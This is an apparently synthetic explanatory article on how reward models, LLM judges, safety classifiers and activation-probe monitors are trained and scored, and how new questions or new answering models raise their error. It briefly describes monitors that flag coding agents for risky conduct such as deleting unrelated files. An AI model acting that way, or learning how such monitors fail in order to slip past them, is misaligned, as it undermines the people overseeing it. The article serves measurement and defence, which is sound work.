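# Prompt shift and response shift: how learned judges fail on new questions and on new answerers

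## What learned judges are and how they are trained and scored

A learned judge is a trained model that scores, compares or classifies the prompts people send to a language model, or the model's replies. AI developers use judges wherever human readers would be too slow or too expensive. Judges rank competing models, block dangerous requests, flag misbehaving software agents and provide the feedback used to train new models.

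Learned judges are most reliable on inputs that resemble their training examples. Inputs change when users ask new questions (prompt shift) and when developers replace or retrain the model that answers them (response shift). A judge that handles one of these changes can still fail on the other, so it matters what input each judge receives, where its training data came from, and which measure of accuracy its developers report.

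### Four kinds of judge

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the chatbot drafts two answers. A *reward model* reads the question with each draft separately and gives each draft a number, which should be higher for the better answer. The number can serve as the reward that a chatbot learns to increase during training, or it can be used to pick the best of several drafts. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with the success of ChatGPT's release.

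An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) that gives its verdict in words or grades. A shop comparing its new customer-service bot with the old one might give a strong language model a customer's question and both bots' replies, and ask which reply is better. Lambert reprints an early prompt for such comparisons from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It instructs the judge to ignore the order and length of the replies and the names of the assistants, to explain itself briefly, and to end with a letter for A, B or a tie. Other LLM judges grade one response at a time. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used grades from 0 to 9 as the reward for training other models, so the LLM judge took the place of the reward model. This takes a lot of computing hardware. The default set-up used four eight-GPU machines for the model in training and another four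 for the judge.

When a user asks for help with a threatening letter to a neighbour, a *safety classifier* can label the request unsafe, and the application then declines. According to *Defensive M2S* (2026), Llama Guard pioneered the use of fine-tuned language models for this job in 2023, with six categories of harm. Some classifiers read only the request, and others also read the reply. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) gives a template for each case, and both require "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of the output. *TRACE* (2026) describes PolyGuard, a classifier for 17 languages that predicts whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. Changing the answering model does not change the input to a classifier that reads only the request, at least on the first turn of a conversation.

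A *monitor* watches a deployed model for misuse or misbehaviour. For example, a programmer who leaves a coding agent running overnight might want an alert if it deletes files unrelated to the task. In *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, Tarre (2026) reported on a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning after each session and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

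Other monitors use activations instead of text. Activations are the vectors of numbers that a language model computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word), and an *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes these vectors as input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the monitored model, which produces the activations anyway, whereas adding a second language model of similar ability could double that cost. Their probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

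| Judge | Reads | Returns | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A prompt and one response | A number | Training a model, choosing among drafts |
| LLM judge | A prompt and one or two responses | A grade or verdict, often with reasons | Ranking models, supplying rewards |
| Safety classifier | A prompt, a response or both | Safe or unsafe, sometimes with a category | Blocking |
| Monitor | A transcript or activations | A flag or a suspicion score | Alerting people, calling in a stronger judge |

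The categories overlap in practice. The system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* runs a probe on all traffic and sends whatever the probe flags to a stronger second stage, which combines the probe with a language-model classifier. The second stage takes both sides of the conversation as input, because an answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless without the question that used the phrase to mean chemical reagents.

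### How a reward model learns from pairs

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then sample two answers from it for each prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one.

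The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into something a network can fit. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that response 1 beats response 2 to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any difference into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

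$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

In the wine stain example, the reward model might give 1.5 to the answer that recommends blotting with cold water and 0.3 to the one that recommends a hot wash. The difference is 1.2, so the model's probability that the annotator chooses cold water is $\sigma(1.2)$, or about 0.77. If the annotator does choose cold water, the loss is $-\log 0.77$, or about 0.26. If the annotator chooses the hot wash, which had a probability of 0.23, the loss is about 1.46. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference has size 0.23 in the first case and 0.77 in the second, so the gradient on the two rewards is more than three times as large when the model ranks the answers wrongly. If training widens the gap in favour of cold water to 2.5, the probability of that choice rises to 0.92 and its loss falls to about 0.08.

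Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The added amount could even vary from prompt to prompt, because the two responses in a pair share a prompt. Scores of 4 on a cooking question and 1 on a legal question therefore do not show that the cooking answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It recommends testing a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effect, and not reading the raw score as an absolute measure.

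The network is normally a language model with a small extra layer that converts the internal state at the last token into a single number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) built its reward models this way from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Developers commonly train on the data only once to avoid overfitting.

A large preference data set can cover far fewer prompts than it has pairs. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert notes that pairs from one prompt are highly correlated, and that shuffling all the pairs together made the reward model overfit. OpenAI addressed this by averaging the loss over all the pairs from each prompt.

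### How the other judges learn

Developers can prompt an LLM to act as a judge, but many now fine-tune one, because a small specialised judge can match a much larger prompted model. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training recipes, which all start from questions with two candidate responses and a known correct verdict. In the paper's own data, each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer to a problem with a checkable solution, so the correct verdict doesn't depend on anyone's preference.

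Most recipes then use a teacher, a stronger model that writes sample judgments. For the baseline judges in *J4R* (2025), the teacher, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote 20 judgments for each pair, and the researchers sorted these into right and wrong by the known verdict. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the new judge to imitate the right judgments. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make a right judgment more likely relative to a wrong one.

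Reinforcement learning can train a judge without a teacher. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) trained biomedical judges this way on about 27,000 synthetic pairs. The judge wrote its own judgment and received a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the label and 0 if it did not. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, a judgment with bad reasoning can still receive a 1.

Safety classifiers learn from labelled text. Anthropic generates that text synthetically from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

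Fitting an activation probe is a smaller job. Kramár and colleagues run labelled prompts through the language model and store the activation vector $x_j$ of every token at one middle layer. The simplest probe has one weight per coordinate, collected in a vector $w$, and a constant $b$. For a prompt of $n$ tokens it estimates the probability of harm as

$$p = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\Big).$$

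Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ comes close to 1 on harmful prompts and to 0 on harmless ones, without changing the language model. The loss is cross-entropy, the same negative logarithm as before, applied to one labelled example instead of a pair. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, apply probes to whole exchanges. Each exchange has a single label, but their probe gives an estimate at every token, so it can flag a response while the model is still writing. They average the score over a sliding window during training so that one odd token doesn't trigger a flag. Unlike a judge that reads text, a probe depends on the particular model it was trained on, because its weights refer to that model's internal coordinates.

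### How developers score a judge

The basic measure for judges that compare responses is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the better response higher. A judge that gets 150 of 200 pairs right scores 75%, while random guessing would score 50%. LLM judges are known to favor whichever response comes first (or second), so Singh and colleagues report *consistent accuracy*, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both orders. A judge that always picks the first response scores 50% on pairwise accuracy when the order is random, but zero on consistent accuracy.

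A judge is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. A Bradley-Terry reward model's confidence is the probability it gives to its preferred response. The usual summary of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) computes by sorting predictions into equal-width bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps weighted by bin size. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. It is 90% confident in 60 of them and gets 48 (80%) right, and it is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 (60%) right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

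A judge can have a low ECE and still be bad. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes a model that is shown ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and always answers "cat" with 70% confidence. Its ECE is zero, but it cannot tell which pictures show cats. ECE also depends on the number of bins, which is a reason to be wary of small differences between papers.

Classifiers and monitors score single cases, so they need other measures. One is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose a classifier gives three harmful requests scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

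The classifier also needs a *threshold*, the score above which it blocks a request. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three harmful requests and wrongly flags one of the four harmless ones. Its *false positive rate* is therefore 25%, and its *false negative rate*, the share of harmful requests it misses, is 33%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score halved on a new kind of traffic, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the classifier would catch nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

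In practice, thresholds are far stricter about false positives because harmful requests are rare. If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, a classifier that catches 90 of them and flags 0.1% of the rest raises about 1,090 flags, of which about 1,000 are mistaken. Cunningham and colleagues used this 0.1% rate in their first comparison of classifiers, setting each threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic reports that the finished system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of live traffic. Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. All these thresholds are tuned to particular traffic, and their error rates may differ on other traffic.

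### Held-out tests, on-policy data and off-policy data

Developers usually take these measurements on a held-out test set, a random slice of the data that they keep out of training. This guards against memorisation but reveals little about how a judge handles new inputs, because the slice comes from the same prompts, answering models and annotators as the training data. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in nine out of ten pairs. A judge that only counted words would score 90% on the held-out slice, but 50% on answers from a model whose good and bad answers were equally long. Developers could not detect this shortcut from the held-out score, because it works as well on the slice as on the training data.

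A more informative test must deliberately differ from the training data. Kramár and colleagues share no prompts between their training, validation and test sets. They also draw harmless validation prompts from non-coding traffic and harmless test prompts from coding traffic, so that they do not tune the threshold on the kind of data they test it on. Singh and colleagues use two test sets, one with questions absent from training and one with training questions and newly sampled answers.

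In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model being trained. Responses are *on-policy* if they are sampled from the model the judge is to score, and *off-policy* if they come from any other source, such as another company's model, human writers, or last month's version of the same model. The same set of responses can therefore be on-policy today and off-policy after an update. This happens in every ordinary RLHF run. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the reward model is trained on answers from the model that enters reinforcement learning, so its training data match the policy only at the first step, and each later update moves the policy further from them. Both terms describe only the responses, so a judge trained on fully on-policy data can still be given questions from users that its prompt set doesn't cover.

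## Two ways the inputs can change: new questions and new answerers

If we write the questions and answers a judge receives as separate factors, we can define prompt shift and response shift exactly and calculate how each affects the judge's error.

### The two factors

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the next prompt is $x$. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the author model, the model that writes the responses, answers $x$ with $y$. The judge then receives prompt $x$ together with response $y$ with probability

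$$P(x,y) = p(x)\,\pi(y \mid x).$$

If 2% of the questions on a cooking site ask how long to boil an egg, and the site's chatbot replies "ten minutes" to a quarter of them, then 0.5% of the judge's inputs are that question with that answer.

Some inputs are harder to judge than others. Let $e(x,y)$ be the probability that the judge gets the input $(x,y)$ wrong. Its expected error is the average of $e$ over everything it receives:

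$$\text{Error} = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, e(x,y).$$

*Prompt shift* replaces only $p$, *response shift* replaces only $\pi$, and *joint shift* replaces both. If nobody retrains the judge or changes the correct labels, $e(x,y)$ stays fixed in all three cases, so the error rises only if traffic moves towards inputs that the judge was already bad at. The error can also fall. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, point out that many shifts have no effect on a particular model and that some improve its performance.

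For judges that compare two responses, $\pi$ appears twice. Ackermann and colleagues write the probability of a labelled pair as a product of four terms: the probability of the prompt, the policy's probability of writing each of the two responses, and the probability that an annotator prefers the winner. Reinforcement learning changes only the policy, so when they divide the new probability of a pair by the old one, the prompt and annotator terms cancel. This leaves the ratio of new to old policy probability for each response, multiplied together. If the new policy is three times as likely to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the pair is 1.5 times as common as before.

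Developers can compute this ratio because both policies are language models, which assign a probability to every possible response. Nobody can compute the probability that a user will type a given question, so developers have to estimate prompt shift from samples of traffic.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a judge marks answers as right or wrong. Questions are easy or hard, and answers are plain or persuasive. The judge has these error rates, invented for this example:

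| | Plain answer | Persuasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 5% | 15% |
| Hard question | 20% | 50% |

At first, 10% of the questions are hard, and the author model writes persuasively 10% of the time whatever the question. The judge's inputs are then 81% easy and plain, 9% easy and persuasive, 9% hard and plain, and 1% hard and persuasive. Its error is

$$0.81 \times 5\% + 0.09 \times 15\% + 0.09 \times 20\% + 0.01 \times 50\% = 7.7\%.$$

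The same calculation gives the error after each kind of shift.

| Change | Hard questions | Persuasive answers | Error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 7.7% | |
| Prompt shift | 50% | 10% | 14.5% | 6.8 |
| Response shift | 10% | 50% | 12.5% | 4.8 |
| Joint shift | 50% | 50% | 22.5% | 14.8 |

The two separate rises in error add up to 11.6 points, but the joint shift raises error by 14.8. The extra 3.2 points come from hard questions with persuasive answers, which the judge gets wrong half the time. These make up 1% of inputs at the start, 5% after either shift alone, and 25% after both. A developer who tested new questions and new answers separately and added the results would underestimate the joint rise in error.

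This depends on the numbers in the first table, where persuasion adds 10 points of error on easy questions and 30 on hard ones. If it added 10 on both, the joint rise would equal the sum of the separate rises. If it added none on hard questions, the joint rise would be smaller than the sum.

The extra points also make it unclear how much of the total increase in error is due to the questions. If the questions change first, they account for 6.8 points and the answers for the remaining 8.0. If the answers change first, they account for 4.8 and the questions for 10.0. Zhang and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders, and *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes the same solution. In the example, it assigns 8.4 points to the questions and 6.4 to the answers. These shares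 add up to 14.8, but they don't predict how much reversing one change would lower the error. Bringing back the old questions while keeping the new answers would lower it by 10.0 points, from 22.5% to 12.5%.

### Why the definition has to be conditional

In the example, the author model was equally persuasive on every question. A more realistic model might write persuasively more often on questions it can't answer. Suppose it writes persuasively on 5% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones. If 10% of the questions are hard, 10% of its answers are still persuasive overall, and the judge's error is 8.6%. If 50% are hard, 30% of its answers are persuasive and the error rises to 21%, even though the author model hasn't changed.

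This is pure prompt shift under the definitions above, because the *conditional* distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$, which describes how the author answers each question, hasn't changed. It would also be response shift under a *marginal* definition, which compares the overall mix of responses before and after, regardless of the questions they answer.

Published definitions differ on whether answers depend on the question. Singh and colleagues write the input of a pairwise judge as $\mathcal{Q} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{R}$, a question distribution multiplied by the same response distribution twice. They want to separate two practical changes, new questions and more capable models. But nothing in $\mathcal{R}$ refers to the question, so the formula, read literally, makes questions and answers independent. It omits that new questions bring new answers even when the answerer stays the same.

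For the bluffing author, assuming independence would keep the share of persuasive answers at 10% after the prompt shift and give a predicted error of 14.5%, well below the true 21%. Measuring the new share of persuasive answers would only partly correct the estimate. With 50% hard questions and 30% persuasive answers, treating the two as independent still gives 18.5%, because it assumes persuasive answers are equally common on easy and hard questions. The author gives nearly all of them to hard questions, where they raise the error most.

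Singh and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question from each author model, and kept a question for a model only if that model had produced both a right and a wrong answer. Weak models lost many hard questions because all 20 answers were wrong, and strong models lost many easy ones because all 20 were right. Gemma-2-9B kept 36.1% of the maths questions and Mistral-Small-24B kept 64.6%. With this filter alone, changing the author would also have changed the questions. The researchers therefore removed every question that appeared in only the weak or only the strong set, so their comparison of older and newer authors is close to the conditional definition despite the notation.

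Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, define response shift as a change in the responses while the distribution of prompts stays the same. Their definition of prompt shift is looser, requiring only that the test prompts differ from the training prompts. Their experiments include one test for each kind of shift. If the test data had both a new subject area and a different model writing the responses, the change would still be a prompt shift under their definition, but a joint shift under the factorisation.

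In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) varied the prompt and response independently. They tested a reward model on English texts and their summaries, translating the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German. When they translated only the prompt, the reward model received, for example, a French text with an English summary. Keeping the response identical word for word helps show which part of the input affects the reward model more. It is less useful for predicting errors in deployment, because a chatbot that normally replies in the user's language would rarely produce such a pair.

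A conditional definition can be hard to apply because, to hold $\pi$ fixed, a developer must know how the old author would have answered the new questions. This is easy to find out if the author is a model that the developer can still run. If the old responses came from human writers or from a model that its maker has withdrawn, there may be no way to find out.

There are still two good reasons to prefer it. Zhang and colleagues note that when one step in a process changes, the marginal distribution of everything downstream changes with it, so comparing marginals makes a single cause look like several. Marginals can also hide a change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time and has an accurate camera. Later it starts on the left only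 30% of the time, and its camera is mirrored. The camera reading is "left" 70% of the time in both periods, even though both the starting positions and the camera have changed.

The same can happen to a judge. Suppose hard questions rise from 10% to 50% of the total, while the developer replaces the bluffing author with one that is persuasive on only 15% of hard questions and still on 5% of easy ones. The overall share of persuasive answers stays at 10%, so a dashboard that tracked only that share would show no change, even though the judge's error rose from 8.6% to 15%.

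### When the correct label changes

In a third kind of shift, the prompts and responses stay the same but the correct verdict changes. An answer that names a city's mayor can be right one year and wrong the next. If a company decides to let its chatbot discuss medicine doses, replies that its safety classifier learned to block become acceptable. In the formula, $p$ and $\pi$ are unchanged and $e(x,y)$ changes, because a verdict that used to be right is now an error.

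Machine learning has older names for these cases. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines *covariate shift* as a change in the inputs while the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. A change in the relationship between input and label is usually called *concept shift*. A judge's input is the prompt and response together, so prompt shift and response shift are both covariate shift, while a change in the correct label for a given input is concept shift. In statistics, however, "response" often means the output variable. *Distribution-Based Categorization of Classifier Transfer Learning* (2017) uses "response shift" for a change in the labels while the inputs stay the same, which is the opposite of its meaning for learned judges.

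Covariate shift can do harm even though the correct verdict on each input stays the same. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the reward model. If no setting of its parameters matches human preferences everywhere, training finds the setting that best fits the old policy's responses, and a different setting would best fit the new policy's. Even unlimited training pairs from the old policy wouldn't close that gap.

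A verdict can reverse even when the labelling rule stays the same. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward models, starts from four responses in different styles and has a language model write a separate prompt to suit each one. In one case the responses all define "armed robbery". A terse, formal definition is the best answer to a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one is best for a safety workshop for teenagers. The rule for both prompts is that a response should suit the request, so a judge that always prefers the formal version is failing under prompt shift.

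Label changes are hardest to separate from response shift when people form their standards while reading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine industry practitioners use a tool for building automatic graders. The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also led them to revise their criteria, and some went back to change earlier grades. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. A new author model could therefore change the correct labels as well as the responses. For example, a customer-service manager who has never seen a chatbot invent a refund policy may have no rule about it until a new model does so.

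Nine people are too few to show how common this is, but the study suggests a simple check, which is to have graders mark a sample of old responses again after seeing the new ones. If their verdicts on the old responses change by more than their usual inconsistency, the labelling rule has probably changed. Experimenters can also try to keep the rule the same. For their prompt-shift test, Lin and colleagues used data sets marked by the same labellers, and for response shift they had GPT-4 follow the procedure behind the original labels. LeVine and colleagues also tested text with randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words, and they acknowledge that the original preferences may no longer hold when the text is heavily altered.

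### Conversations, system prompts, agents and prompt-only classifiers

The definitions are simplest for one question and one answer. In a conversation, the earlier answers become part of the next prompt. With user messages $u_1, u_2$ and replies $y_1, y_2$, the probability of a two-turn conversation is

$$p(u_1)\,\pi(y_1 \mid u_1)\,p(u_2 \mid u_1,y_1)\,\pi(y_2 \mid u_1,y_1,u_2).$$

Only the first message is independent of the author model. Wibowo and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning, where the starting state is a separate factor only at the beginning of an episode and every later state results from earlier steps.

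Suppose users ask a hard question after 10% of plain answers and 30% of persuasive ones. If a new author model raises the share of first answers that are persuasive from 10% to 50%, the share of second-turn questions that are hard rises from 12% to 20%, although users react to each kind of answer as before. For a judge that scores each turn separately, this is response shift in the first turn and joint shift in the second. For a judge that scores the whole conversation, it is response shift throughout, because only the $\pi$ terms have changed. Developers therefore need to decide what counts as one input before they name the shift.

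Changing a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a chatbot, can cause either kind of shift, depending on what the judge reads. If a shop adds "answer in one friendly sentence", the replies change although the model's weights do not. If the judge also reads the system prompt, this is prompt shift, since part of $x$ has changed and the model follows the same $\pi$. If the judge reads only the customer's question and the reply, it is response shift for that judge, since the questions look the same and the answers look different. Singh and colleagues' data contain such hidden instructions for the maths questions: they chose at random among four templates for the author models, some of which asked for step-by-step solutions, but the judge's prompt contained only the problem and the two responses.

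So the "author" in these definitions is everything the judge can't see that affects the answer. It includes the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, and technical changes such as quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Wibowo and colleagues count quantisation as a shift but exclude ordinary learning updates, because they study how well the learning agent copes with outside changes. For a judge, the agent's learning is an outside change, so every update to the policy can cause response shift.

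An agent's transcript contains text from a third source. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, write it as a task $x$ followed by alternating actions $a_t$ and observations $o_t$, such as a command and the tool output that comes back. With $h_t$ for everything before step $t$, and $T$ for the behaviour of the tools, its probability is

$$p(x)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,T(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

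A new agent that issues different commands will get different output from the same tools, but this is still response shift because $T$ is unchanged. If a website changes its layout or a search engine starts returning hostile text, $T$ changes. This is neither prompt shift nor response shift, and it is best for developers to record it separately as a change of environment.

Gill and colleagues built classifiers that predict from a transcript whether an agent will succeed, and tested them separately on new agents and new benchmarks. Classifiers trained on one agent's transcripts had an average AUROC of 0.86 on that agent's transcripts of new tasks and 0.80 on other agents' transcripts. This comparison isolates the effect of changing the agent well, because none of the test tasks appeared in training. Results on a new benchmark are harder to interpret, because the tools usually change as well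 as the tasks.

For a safety classifier that reads only the prompt, response shift is undefined. Its error $e(x)$ doesn't depend on $y$, and the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ add up to 1 for each prompt, so the author model drops out of the formula:

$$\text{Error} = \sum_x p(x)\,e(x).$$

On the first turn of a conversation, replacing the chatbot therefore doesn't change the classifier's error, unless the label depends on what the chatbot would do. For example, if the classifier predicts which requests will trick the current chatbot into a harmful answer, a request that tricked the old chatbot may fail on the new one, which changes the correct label even though the prompt is the same.

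An activation probe is different even when it monitors only prompts, because it depends on the particular model it was trained on.

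## Experiments that change only the questions or only the answers

To measure how much each kind of shift worsens a judge's performance, an experimenter needs four test sets: familiar questions with familiar answers, new questions with familiar answers, familiar questions with new answers, and new questions with new answers. LeVine and colleagues ran what appears to be the first such test of a reward model in 2023. Other work from around that time changed the prompts and responses together.

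### Translating posts and summaries

The OpenAssistant project built the reward model on DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than those used in today's judges. Each English text had two summaries, and human annotators had preferred one of them. The table gives the model's results before and after LeVine and colleagues machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both, averaged over the three target languages.

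| Text | Summaries | Accuracy | Drop in points | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 2.0 | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 6.6 | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 7.9 | 19.8% |

The model began 22.3 points above chance. Translating the summaries removed 30% of that margin, and translating the texts removed 9%.

The joint drop of 7.9 points is slightly smaller than the sum of the two separate drops, 8.6 points, perhaps because the text and the summary are both in French when they shift together. In the invented example with hard questions and persuasive answers, the joint drop was larger than the sum. The joint drop is smaller than the sum in all three languages, by 0.5 to 0.9 points, but the three tests reuse the same English pairs, so they are not independent.

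ECE fell when only the texts were translated and rose when only the summaries were. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, and the table implies an average confidence of about 87% on the English pairs, 81% with translated texts and 86% with translated summaries. If so, translating the texts lowered the model's confidence more than its accuracy, while translating the summaries lowered its accuracy by 6.6 points and its confidence by only about one point. A drop in accuracy without a similar drop in confidence is more dangerous in practice, because a developer who has people check only the low-confidence verdicts would miss many of the new errors.

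Translation makes one large change, so to vary the size of the change, the researchers randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words with a set probability for each word. At 25%, an ordinary sentence about a relationship ends by asking whether "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". Scrambling the summaries lowered accuracy more than scrambling the texts, and even completely random texts lowered it less than the researchers expected.

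Lightly scrambled summaries made the model overconfident, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell as well, and calibration ended up better than on the original English. The model's confidence was therefore most misleading on mildly unfamiliar summaries. The translation results resembled those at about 15% scrambling, where the model was overconfident.

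### Explicit and implied reward models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can train a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained chatbot then implies a reward for any response:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the chatbot before this training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. If training made the chatbot four times as likely to write answer A and half as likely to write answer B, A has the higher implied reward. Lin and colleagues compared these implied reward models with explicit ones, which have a separate scoring layer, to find out which kind copes better with shift.

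They trained both kinds on each of three preference data sets, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out slices of the training data, the two kinds were about even, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On five other data sets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. The average gap was 3 points and the largest was 7.

Both kinds of model lost much more than 3 points when tested on data sets they weren't trained on. Averaged over the nine combinations of language model and training set, accuracy fell by about 10 points for explicit models and 13 for implied ones. Some of that fall may be because the other test sets were harder, which we can check by comparing two models on the same test. On the test set of HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with human preference labels, an explicit model trained on HH-RLHF scored 70.4%, about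 12 points more than one trained on a data set called UltraFeedback (58.0%). But on the test set from Chatbot Arena, the UltraFeedback model scored 74.4%, about the same as a model trained on Chatbot Arena itself (74.1%).

Those comparisons change the prompts, the responses and often the annotators at once. Two further tests by Lin and colleagues were more controlled. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback, kept its validation prompts and had two Llama-3-8B models write new responses. The explicit reward model did better under both shifts. These results help a developer choose a type of reward model, but they can't show which shift is worse, because the two tests used different tasks, training data and labellers.

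The researchers then used the reward models to train a small chatbot over repeated rounds. In each round, the chatbot wrote eight answers to every prompt, the reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a new pair for DPO. The prompts differed from those used to train the reward models, and the chatbot changed every round, so the reward models were used under joint shift. The chatbot's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, started at 10.1%. After two rounds it reached 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implied one.

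*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares LLM judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges did better on fixed tests but were generally not the better source of rewards for training a policy. This could be because the policy's responses change during training, but the experiments don't establish that, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently.

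Explicit models didn't win every comparison in Lin and colleagues' work either. When both models were trained on Chatbot Arena and tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, the implied model scored 60.1% and the explicit model 56.3%. The implied model's largest lead was on reasoning problems.

### Rewording the answers and changing the subject

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a similar exception and an explanation for the general pattern. They trained explicit and implied reward models on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then tested these reward models on 200 held-out pairs, on the same pairs with both responses reworded or translated by GPT-4.1, and on maths and code problems.

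| Test pairs | Explicit | Implied |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, reworded in English | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, responses in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, responses in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models averaged 66.5% on the three rewritten versions and 62.1% on the new subjects, so the change of subject lowered their score more. The implied models averaged 60.2% on the rewritten versions but 72.0% on the new subjects, higher than their score on familiar data. Individual results varied widely around these averages. The explicit models did as well on code as on their own test set, but scored close to chance on RewardBench maths.

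Razin and colleagues trace the different reactions to rewording to how each model computes its reward. An explicit reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $h_{x,y}$, the vector that the language model computes for prompt $x$ and response $y$. Suppose training adjusts only those weights. One update on a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$ then changes the reward of another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

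$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_c} - h_{x,y_r} \big\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranked the pair wrongly, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The reward of $\bar y$ rises if its vector is closer in direction to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. These vectors tend to reflect meaning, so the reward of a reworded good answer can rise even if it shares no words with the original.

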